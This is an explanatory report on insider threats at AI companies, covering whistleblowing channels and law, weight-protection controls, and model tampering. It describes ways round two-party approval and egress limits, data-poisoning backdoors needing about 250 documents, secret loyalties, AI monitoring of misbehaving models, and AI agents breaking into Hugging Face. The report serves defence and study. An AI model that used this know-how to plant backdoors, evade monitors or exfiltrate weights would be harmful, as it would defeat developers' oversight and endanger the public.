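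An AI company's list might include copying model weights to a personal device, borrowing someone else's login, hiding a recorder, and asking a colleague to make it look as if you are in the office. Listing the last item could have helped at Google, where another employee scanned Linwei Ding's badge while he was in China. Someone who would otherwise think of this as a small favour may refuse, or at least mention the request, if they have seen it on the list.

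The co-workers disagreed about who should receive a report. Some would tell only their supervisor because they didn't know anyone in the security office, while others had friends there and would bypass the supervisor. Some saw their supervisor once a year. A company would therefore benefit from accepting reports through either route and training managers to pass them to the reporting desk. Wood and Marshall-Mies also recommend keeping the reporter's name from everyone except the security managers, acknowledging each report and, where appropriate, telling the reporter the outcome. The co-workers wanted training in small groups, with stories about ordinary people instead of famous spies. Sixteen years later, the experts PERSEREC (2019) interviewed still wanted clearer policies, training based on realistic scenarios, and better relations between supervisors and security managers.

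None of this research tested whether a particular wording or route produced more reports. Promising that nobody will be dismissed automatically might help as much as any list, because people in the discussion groups were so afraid of ruining a colleague. Several managers thought zero-tolerance rules discouraged people from reporting themselves or one another, and some proposed a safe harbour for employees who come forward.

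### Do hotlines work?

Organisations most often discover fraud by their own staff through tips. Tips exposed 43% of the 1,921 cases in the 2024 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body. That was more than three times the share of any other method, and employees provided just over half of the tips. The figures come from investigators describing cases they had worked on, so they leave out frauds that nobody found. They may also overstate how well tips would detect the theft of an AI model. Fraud often leaves a supplier unpaid or a customer overcharged, and those people complain, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so people are less likely to notice the theft.

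*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports that employees and others had made to more than 1,000 American listed companies, using records from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems. In Security Magazine, Welch writes that companies with more reports tended afterwards to have fewer serious lawsuits, smaller settlements and a higher return on assets. He puts the number of companies at roughly 5,000, perhaps because he counted all those in the database rather than only those the published analysis could use.

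Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* explains that the researchers measured hotline use by the number of calls, how much information people gave and how often management followed up. A hotline with many calls would therefore still score badly if nobody answered them. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, conclude that a high number of reports can mean that managers are trying to deal with problems early, not necessarily that the company has more of them.

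Reports may plausibly have prevented lawsuits, but the data can't show that they did. A company with honest managers may get more reports because staff trust it, and fewer lawsuits because it breaks fewer laws, even if the hotline itself does nothing. Profitable companies can also afford both a good compliance department and good lawyers. A fair test would introduce the same hotline at some offices of a company and delay it at others. Until someone runs that test, the safest conclusion is that a busy hotline is no reason for alarm. A company that rewards managers for having few reports will probably teach them to discourage reporting.

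The same caution applies to an AI company with 3,000 employees and no reports in a year. Its staff may be unusually honest, or nobody may trust its reporting channel. To help tell the difference, the company could ask employees in an anonymous survey what they have seen and whether they reported it, as the 1992 federal survey did.

### Which reports the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the largest AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must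 send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform their officers and directors at least quarterly, except anyone the report accuses.

The Act protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A recruiter who learns that an engineer is selling documents would not qualify. Even a safety researcher who reported the sale would usually not be protected, because the Act covers dangers from the developer's own activities. The researcher would be protected if the company unlawfully concealed a theft that SB 53 required it to disclose.

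An older Californian law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills much of this gap. It protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to the authorities, or to someone at work with the power to investigate it. In *Cardenas v. Fanaian* (2015), an employer dismissed a dental hygienist after she told the police that she suspected a co-worker of stealing her wedding ring. A California appeals court upheld a jury's award to her, even though she had accused a colleague, not her employer, of breaking the law. An engineer who reports a colleague's bribe should have similar protection, but the section doesn't require the company to offer an anonymous channel.

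The EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, provided they learned of the breach through work. Organisations with 50 or more workers need an internal channel, must acknowledge a report within seven days, and must usually give a substantive response within three months. People can also report directly to an authority. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office ask follow-up questions. Someone in San Francisco can also use the tool, but would mostly have to rely on American law if the company retaliated.

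A bill in the US Congress fits insider threats better than any of these laws. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with supporters from both parties. As introduced, it would protect people who report a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Employees could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long, sue in federal court. An employment contract couldn't waive their right to sue.

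| Rule | Who has protection | For reporting what | Is a colleague's ordinary crime covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger from the developer's activities; breaches of the Act | Usually not |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Suspected breaches of any state or federal law | Yes |
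| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws | Only if it also breaks a listed law, such as data protection |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Security lapses, public dangers, and breaches of federal law connected with AI work | Probably, if it is a federal crime connected with AI work |

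Employees may also worry that reporting a theft of secrets means revealing them. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. It doesn't protect disclosure to a journalist.

### What the companies promise

Company policies can offer employees more than these laws do, but employees can only compare policies they can read. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed seven companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

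In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which bans retaliation and describes an anonymous hotline. It had a reason to be open about the policy because the news site Vox had reported that May that departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. After the report, OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from such promises. Ending the exit agreements probably did more to encourage reporting than the policy did, because employees are unlikely to use a hotline if they expect to lose a large sum for it.

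Anthropic made its main public commitment on staff reporting in its rules for dangerous models, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version, the company promised staff a way to notify a senior officer anonymously if it broke the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. The channel is well suited to complaints about weak protection for model weights, because the policy set security standards for them, but not to reports of a colleague's expenses fraud.

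In its code of conduct, Google asks employees, including Google DeepMind's staff, to speak up if a colleague or the whole company falls short. Meta's code bans retaliation against people who report misconduct. Both codes clearly cover a colleague who takes a bribe. As listed companies, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta must also let employees complain anonymously about accounting and auditing. Neither company wrote its code with AI in mind, so the codes may be less useful to a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but can't name a broken rule.

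xAI published the least. Its risk management framework of August 2025 mentioned that employees had whistleblower protections for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. It didn't describe a procedure, and most thefts by a colleague would not meet that description.

### When the people who hunt leaks receive the complaints

An employee who reports the company and an employee who steals from it can leave similar traces, because both may open documents outside their usual work, copy them, and contact someone outside the company. An investigator who sees only the logs will find it hard to tell them apart. If the investigator's team also receives complaints, it may learn who complained and be tempted to search that person's files for an offence.

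Reporting a security concern can end badly even when it is unclear who is right, as OpenAI's dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner shows. In 2023 Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate it. According to a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026, he shared the memo with some board members following a break-in at the company, in which an intruder stole information about GPT-4, one of its models. According to OpenAI, the intruder got no further than Slack channels that all its staff could read.

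OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He later said the leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his departure. Neither outsiders nor his colleagues could tell which account was right. Some colleagues probably concluded that warning the board is dangerous, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

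A reporting desk with no investigators on it reduces this suspicion, but it also has to keep reporters' names in a system that investigators can't search. Investigators should need approval from outside the security department before they compare the time of an anonymous report with network logs. Complaints about the security team itself should go to a board member or an outside law firm. The desk can also preserve documents where they are, so that a whistleblower doesn't have to take copies home as evidence.

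These rules mustn't let a thief gain immunity by filing a complaint. If an employee reports a safety problem on Monday and security finds on Tuesday that they have been copying weights, the company has to remove their access at once. Someone who wasn't the subject of the complaint should then decide on any punishment and record what the company would have done if there had been no complaint. That record would also be useful in court, given the burden of proof in SB 53.

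### Warnings that OpenAI received

Some OpenAI employees came to believe that reporting security weaknesses had made little difference. According to NDTV, which cites five unnamed people familiar with the matter, staff began warning about security before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and took their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

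One concern was how much any employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's complexity may once have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now sift through it. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. Three of the people added that employees often altered internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models, but OpenAI hadn't regularly checked the tools' security.

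OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments, and that its recent actions showed that the programme was working. It said that the shared store doesn't contain the model weights or all of its code, that much of the most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Two of the sources also described a change of direction, and one of them said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

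The account has limits, because people who gave warnings tend to remember them as clearer than they were, and an employee who hears nothing back may not know what managers fixed. But OpenAI and one of the sources both say that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work, which suggests that the warnings were at least partly right. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared code store. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks harder.

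The staff had already spoken and the right people had heard them, so better protection for whistleblowers wouldn't have solved this problem. A company can have good reasons to reject a warning. Dividing up a code repository slows everyone who works in it, and Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders in such a tight race "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If managers accept a risk for the sake of speed, a named executive should sign the decision, give reasons and set a date to review it. The employee who raised the warning should get a copy. One reason federal employees gave for keeping quiet about wrongdoing they saw was that they believed nobody would do anything about it.

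## Which engineering controls stop one employee from taking or misusing a model?

Engineering controls can limit what a compromised employee does even when nobody has noticed or reported a problem. Most follow the rule of *least privilege*, which gives each person and program only the access needed for the current task. OpenAI's shared code repository broke that rule by letting engineers see a great deal of work they had no part in.

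### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels for judging these controls, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker it should withstand. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*.

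Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the scale from weights to know-how. They kept the five kinds of attacker and added six ways to attack, including drawing an employee out in conversation, learning from former staff, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Each level includes everything required by the levels below it:

| Level | Strongest attacker it should withstand | Some of the protections it adds against insiders who could leak know-how |
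|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover algorithmic insights |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need the material; a formal exit process |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Administrator access for one task at a time; documented walls between projects; no removable drives |
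| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Two people for the most sensitive material; searches on leaving secure rooms |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a leading state's help | One top-secret project per person; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

RAND put insiders at level 3, alongside criminal gangs. An insider usually has much less money and skill than a gang but starts with access, and RAND judged that a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. Level 3 suits an employee who acts alone. If a foreign intelligence service recruits or plants the employee, the company faces a level 4 or 5 attacker with an insider's access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect level 4 security to confine a planted employee to one area of research, but accept that detecting one would remain difficult.

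The levels rest on expert judgement. For the know-how report, 20 specialists assessed how feasible the attacks were and how well the controls would work, most of them in a workshop exercise in May 2025. Nobody has shown what share of insiders a company at level 3 would stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn against using their lists as a compliance checklist.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

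A company can keep model weights on a limited number of servers, and RAND's level 2 already bars them from laptops. Nobody can confine know-how this way, because researchers need to discuss it, write it down and build on it. Participants in the RAND workshop said that an idea as small and valuable as the attention mechanism, which is at the heart of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

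People can often collect sensitive information just by looking at screens, desks and the like. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which testers tried this at 46 companies. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. These weren't specifically AI companies, but a whiteboard in a research office is just as easy to read.

A stolen training method is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to train a model with it. But the method can improve every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival may discover the same method independently within weeks, so a company has to decide which secrets are worth protecting and for how long.

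### Fewer people, for less time

The simplest control is to remove access from everyone who doesn't need it. As an illustration, if each person with access to the weights had a one in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 39% with 500 people and 2% with 20. The real benefit is probably smaller, because someone recruiting an insider doesn't pick people at random and can quickly research a list of 20 names.

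The next step is to replace *standing access*, which is permission that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it, with just-in-time access. An administrator who has to repair a storage system, for example, first files a request stating the task. The access system then issues a login that works only on those machines and expires after a few hours, and it records what the administrator does. A blackmailed administrator who wanted to copy the weights would first have to invent a reason for access and leave a record of it.

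This control is weak if the system grants every request automatically, because it then improves the records without blocking anyone. Engineers can't wait for permission when a service fails, so companies keep emergency accounts, which can become standing access again if nobody checks how staff use them. An engineer like Owen, whose ordinary work includes copying weights, will always have a plausible reason to ask for access. The people who run the permission system may also be able to grant themselves any access they like.

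### A second person's approval

*Two-party authorisation* is a technical rule that lets a sensitive action run only after a second authorised person approves it. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections, known as ASL-3, in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to its model weights among more than 100 security controls. An approver needs to see which files will move, where they will go and why in order to judge a request. The approval should be valid for that transfer only, or an engineer could get permission for a routine backup and then send the files somewhere else.

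The rule's level of protection depends on who approves the request. In this hypothetical example, 50 colleagues can approve a copy of the weights, and one of them is secretly working with the requester. Any honest colleague who read the false request would refuse it.

| Who approves | Chance that the false request succeeds |
|---|---|
| A random colleague, if honest colleagues always read requests | 1 in 50, or 2% |
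| A random colleague, if honest colleagues skip the reading three times in ten | 2% + (98% × 30%), or about 31% |
| A colleague chosen by the requester | 100% |
| A colleague who approves everything unread | 100% |

A requester who can choose the approver doesn't need an accomplice, only a colleague known for approving everything. If the system picks approvers at random but lets the requester see who was selected and cancel before that person reads the request, the requester can keep trying until the accomplice is selected. Fifty tries would give them a 64% chance. The system should therefore hide the approver's name or treat repeated cancellations as a warning.

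Approvers are more likely to approve requests without reading them when they receive too many. At ten minutes each, 200 requests a day would take 33 hours to read. Requiring a second person's approval therefore works best for rare actions, such as moving a full set of weights out of a protected network. Companies also require a second person to review code changes, mainly to catch errors and sabotage.

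An outsider can also try to compromise both people, which is why Owen's blackmailer asked for the names of the two colleagues who could approve a copy. Someone who has stolen two logins can approve their own request without recruiting anybody.

An administrator who can switch off the approval rule doesn't need an approver. Threshold cryptography, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at level 3, is a stronger version of the rule. The company divides a secret key into, say, five parts held by five people, and any three parts together can unlock the data. An administrator with one part can't get round the rule by changing a setting, because the data can't be decrypted without two more parts. But the company has to make sure the holders are reachable and don't lose their parts.

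### Weights that only the hardware can read

Encrypting stored weights protects them if someone steals a disk, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them into memory to run the model. An administrator with full control of the server can copy them from there.

Some modern processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the server's administrator can't read. Before the program receives the key to decrypt the model's weights, the processor sends a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded. A separate key server releases the key only if that program is on an approved list. The processor then decrypts the weights inside the sealed area, so the administrator can restart or repair the server but sees only encrypted data.

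Anyone who can add to the list of approved programs can approve one that writes the weights to a file, so changes to the list also need a second person's approval. The method works much better for a finished model serving customers than for one still in development, because researchers constantly write new programs to inspect and alter weights. A skilled attacker with physical access may also defeat the hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list drilling, freezing and disturbing a chip's timing among the known techniques. Few employees could do this alone, but a data-centre technician could let in someone who can.

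Companies disclose little about how fully they have adopted these controls. In August 2026, OpenAI promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its stronger models in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, but did not describe these measures.

### Slowing the way out

An *egress limit* is a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. Because model weights are large, the cap can make them slow to copy out. Anthropic introduced egress limits, which it called preliminary, with its other ASL-3 controls.

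Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day. Copying them out takes 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 days, even for someone who uses the whole allowance. The limit helps only if someone notices during that time, so the calculation below also assumes, for illustration, a 1% chance of discovery each day:

| How the thief copies the weights | Time needed | Chance of discovery before the end |
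|---|---|---|
| At full size, under a single limit | 100 days | 63% |
| Compressed to half the size, with some loss of quality | 50 days | 39% |
| At full size, through ten machines that each have their own limit | 10 days | 10% |

A careless design can therefore undo most of the benefit. The company has to apply the limit to the whole protected network, and people have to review the alerts. Google logged Linwei Ding's uploads, but nobody searched the logs in time.

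A business that sells access to its model can't put all its traffic under one low limit either. A billion answers a day at two kilobytes each come to two terabytes, twice the size of the weights in this example. The company needs a separate route for answers, and a thief who controls the software on that route could hide pieces of the weights among the answers. The company also has to make exceptions to the limit when it moves a model between data centres, and an insider may wait for one.

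Egress limits don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, but a thief gains nothing from an encrypted drive without the key. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman describes this approach as designing systems so that several independent controls must fail at once before a catastrophe can happen. The controls are independent only if different people run them. A single administrator who can raise the egress limit, approve programs and appoint approvers can defeat all of them.

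The limit is almost useless for protecting know-how. Ding took about 14,000 pages. Even at a generous megabyte a page, that is 14 gigabytes, which would take a day and a half to leave the network under the limit.

### Separate code and projects

For secrets this small, the main engineering defence is to let fewer people read them by separating information into areas that security specialists call compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of Dr Chen, a fictional researcher who prepares training data. Another team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how different kinds of data affect that recipe.

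When an employee needs part of another team's recipe and the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the other team's leader sends her a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, the summary travels through a logged channel, and a monitoring system flags it as the first such transfer between the two teams. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy contains a hidden marker that would identify it as hers if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people together hand her a drive containing the summary.

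From level 2 onwards, Dr Chen can do her job without the recipe, and that step requires little more than a manager's judgement. The higher levels mainly make the separation harder to evade and leaks easier to trace. At every level, a member of the recipe team can still memorise the recipe, but compartments keep that person from learning everyone else's.

OpenAI set new limits in 2025 on which employees could see sensitive projects, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The limits resembled the rules for OpenAI's o1 model, which only approved staff could discuss in shared parts of the office. OpenAI also reportedly kept proprietary technology on offline systems and blocked outside network connections unless someone had approved them. The company didn't respond to TechRadar's request for comment.

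A company that keeps its code in one shared GitHub repository can't easily limit who reads each part of it. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that GitHub grants permission to read a whole repository, not individual folders, so an engineer who needs one folder can read the others. GitHub can require a colleague to review any change, but that doesn't limit what people see. To hide a project, the company has to move it to a separate repository, as OpenAI says it has done with much of its most sensitive work. Engineers then find it harder to search all the code at once or make a single change that affects several projects.

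### AI tools that widen one person's reach

The Hacktron researchers used an employee's AI tool to reach that repository in July 2026. They started at OpenAI's public discussion forum, where people could sign in with their OpenAI accounts. According to Plumb, a flaw in how the forum handled uploaded images let the researchers run their own code on its server. A separate flaw in OpenAI's login system then let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in to the forum.

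One of these accounts belonged to an employee who had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's GitHub. The researchers used Codex to propose a harmless change to the shared repository. The whole attack took less than 72 hours, and they used Anthropic's Claude models to help develop it. They stopped before reading any source code, so how much further they could have gone is unknown. About 14 hours after Hacktron reported the login fault, OpenAI confirmed the fix.

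The Hacktron case involved a compromised account, but a bribed employee with the same connections would already have had the access that the researchers needed a flaw to get. Hacktron pointed out that people also connect Codex and ChatGPT to Slack and email, so a single login can expose secrets in several places.

An internal assistant may expose restricted code even when nobody steals an account. If it can search the whole codebase, its answers may reveal code from projects that the person asking has no permission to open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about this. The assistant should check the user's permissions before it retrieves a document. That check doesn't help if the company has trained the assistant on the documents, because it can then repeat them without retrieving them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues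 therefore want companies to review any use of sensitive know-how as training data.

Restricting permissions isn't enough, because an AI assistant can also help employees misuse access they legitimately have. Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan asked OpenAI's internal AI tool which meetings were coming up and where. Ding spent about a year copying Google's documents, but an AI agent with his permissions might have found and sorted the same material in days. A company can limit how much an agent may read in an hour and raise an alert when it opens projects unrelated to its user's work. Plumb quotes the security adviser Erik Avakian, who recommends giving each agent its own identity, the narrowest possible permissions and a login that soon expires. The separate identity also lets the company distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

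OpenAI announced a cut in such privileges in August 2026, the month after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then reduced standing privileges in its research systems, removed vulnerable shared services and isolated risky programs from the internet. These steps were meant to contain AI agents, and OpenAI didn't announce any cut in employees' own access. The changes may still hinder an insider, because an employee who controls a program can use that program's access.

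### Contractors and departing staff

Contractors need narrower access than employees, because the AI company doesn't choose them, manage them or see most of their work. A contractor who labels training data, for example, doesn't need access to a model that is being tested. The company can give each contractor a personal login that works only for the contracted project and only on a company-managed device. The login should expire when the contract does. If everyone at the supplier shared one login, the company couldn't tell who did what.

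The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview got in with the help of a contractor's legitimate access and by guessing the model's web address. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want internal test models to require strong authentication and be hard to find from outside, even at level 1. A secret address is useful only in addition to a permission check. These controls fail when a supplier's employee gives a login to a friend, or when a project manager gives the whole supplier an employee-level account to save time.

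When someone leaves, the company has to withdraw all their access the same day. Disabling the main login may leave other access in place, such as through a password for an outside service, a key stored in a program, or an AI agent still running under the person's name. At level 2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect the company to recover devices, confirm that the person has returned or deleted data from personal accounts, and remind them of their continuing duties.

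No exit process can erase what a researcher remembers, and these steps come too late to stop someone who has already copied the files, as Ding had and as xAI alleges Xuechen Li had. When someone gives notice, a company can therefore learn more from reviewing the previous few months' logs than from a signed exit form. Ding, for example, signed a false affidavit.

### Misuse without theft

An employee can do serious harm with a model without copying it. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Some staff also work with *helpful-only* models, which are trained without the usual safeguards and will help with requests that the public version refuses. An insider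 could use one to plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or lend their access to someone who wants to.

Companies can't delete the helpful-only versions of their models, because they need them for safety tests. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much the model helped people write virology protocols. If testers had used only the public version, its refusals could have hidden how much the model was able to help.

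A company can give each employee only the model access their task requires. An employee testing a model on virology would get a version without biological safeguards for the length of the trial, but its safeguards against cyberattacks would stay on. A colleague who writes software would get the ordinary version. The company should run the unrestricted version on a few servers, with no internet connection unless the test requires one, and give it no access to internal code.

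The company also needs to record every request and answer in a log that the tester can't edit, and have someone outside the tester's team review a sample. Even then, misuse is hard to recognise, because a safety tester's job is to ask for dangerous things. The reviewer has to compare each request with the approved test plan. For example, a question about making a virus spread more easily may fall within the plan during the trial but not three weeks after it ends.

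The company can also use automated monitoring. After deciding that a forthcoming model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI began to monitor all use of it that involves tools such as code execution or web access. Detectors check the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough AI reviewers. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

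OpenAI built this system to catch misbehaving models, but it should also catch an employee who directs Astra to break into a computer, since it checks for unauthorised access and data theft. The rule as OpenAI describes it doesn't cover conversations without tools, so this check could miss an employee who only asked Astra for instructions.

Someone with access to the weights may be able to avoid the safeguards by giving a private copy a little further training, so controls on misuse depend on controls on copying. Controls on copying aren't enough to prevent misuse, though, because an egress limit that would delay the weights for 100 days would still let a page of dangerous instructions through at once.

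Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies tell regulators how many people can use each type of internal model, and how the company logs and restricts that use. They would keep these details out of public reports because these could help a malicious insider find gaps.

### What the controls cost in speed

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that levels 1 and 2 add little burden to daily work, while staff begin to notice the restrictions at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole company operates. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong controls are necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether a company's secrets are valuable enough to justify the disruption.

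OpenAI said that its stricter research environments in 2026 had come at "great cost" and delayed frontier research. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its defences. Monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release. These measures were part of a large programme to contain AI agents, so they are a poor guide to the burden of restricting staff. No AI company is known to have published how much slower its researchers work under two-party authorisation or divided code.

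How much a control slows a company down probably depends most on how often it interrupts someone. Few people need to move a complete set of weights out of a protected network, so a company can require two approvals and a slow transfer without holding up most of its researchers. Limiting what researchers know about each other's projects is far more disruptive, because they exchange ideas every day and often find something useful in a project they weren't working on. A company that starts by protecting the weights can therefore get a good deal of protection with a modest loss of speed, but an employee could still leave knowing how to train the model.

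Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the strictest measures, such as level 5 buildings, clearances and separate supply chains, can take years to prepare, and that some may need a government's help. A company that waits until a foreign state is trying to recruit its staff will not have them ready in time.

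## Which engineering controls stop one employee from secretly changing a model?

An employee who wants to corrupt a model only needs permission to change something that goes into it, as the ByteDance intern had. Egress limits and encrypted drives are little help, because the employee doesn't have to take the model anywhere. Security specialists call protection against secret or unauthorised changes *integrity*. It is harder to achieve for an AI model than for ordinary software because a model learns its behaviour from examples, so an insider can change that behaviour without writing suspicious code.

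### What an employee can alter

| What the insider changes | Example | Why colleagues may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adding conversations that teach the model to obey a secret phrase | Nobody reads millions of examples one by one |
| Training code | Making the program skip some of the safety examples | It looks like an ordinary bug |
| Reward signals, the scores that tell a model during training which answers to prefer | Scoring answers higher when they favour one company | The scores come from thousands of ratings or from another model |
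| Stored weights | Replacing the finished model with a retrained copy | The copy behaves almost identically |
| System prompt | Adding one instruction | It takes effect at once, and customers rarely see the prompt |
| Evaluation results | Deleting a failed test | Managers read the summary, not the model's answers |

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI models, distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from changes that make it serve somebody else. Sabotage that sharply reduces a model's ability is the easiest change to find, because companies compare each new version with earlier ones. It can still waste weeks of expensive training.

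A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a company's name. For example, a coding model might leave a small flaw in every program it writes for one bank but write sound software for everyone else. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

A model with a *secret loyalty* constantly favours one person's or organisation's interests, without needing a trigger. It might recommend one firm's products too often, which testers can discover by asking enough questions about those products. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a model that would secretly plan on behalf of that person or organisation in many situations. They judged that models weren't yet capable of this but might be soon. An insider might use the same poisoned data in either case, and the result would depend on how capable the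 model was.

### How few documents it takes

An attacker needs surprisingly little data to plant a backdoor in a model. To find out how much, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Their models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and the larger ones were trained on far more text.

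The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (word fragments). A model that learned the pattern would write normally until it saw the trigger, then produce gibberish.

Models of every size learned the trigger from 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents weren't enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text (420,000 of 260 billion tokens). Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

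The team chose gibberish, which is harmless, because they could measure it without any further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and more training on clean text gradually weakened this behavior. Their largest model is small by today's standards, so 250 may not be the right number for a frontier model.

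Another experiment by Souly and colleagues is closer to what an insider might do. They *fine-tuned* an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, that is, trained it further on a smaller, selected set of examples, so that it refused harmful requests unless trigger words followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model kept refusing harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard tests.

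Outsiders can plant text on public websites, but they can't be sure that a company will use it. Most fine-tuning data is private, so poisoning it usually takes inside access, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less strictly than text from the web. An insider may also be able to add documents after the data has been filtered. If the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an outsider has to plant about 250,000 to get 250 through, while an insider who can bypass it has to add only 250.

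Corrupting reward signals may take more work, depending on the training method. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which attackers had to mislabel about 5% of the human ratings to plant a backdoor. In another experiment, with a simpler way of learning from ratings, mislabelling 0.5% was enough to cause harmful behaviour.

### Finding a backdoor afterwards

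The final report of TrojAI, by Reese and colleagues, is mainly about how to detect backdoors in finished models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme in 2020. Research teams submitted detection programs, and evaluators ran them on a mix of clean and tampered models that the teams hadn't seen.

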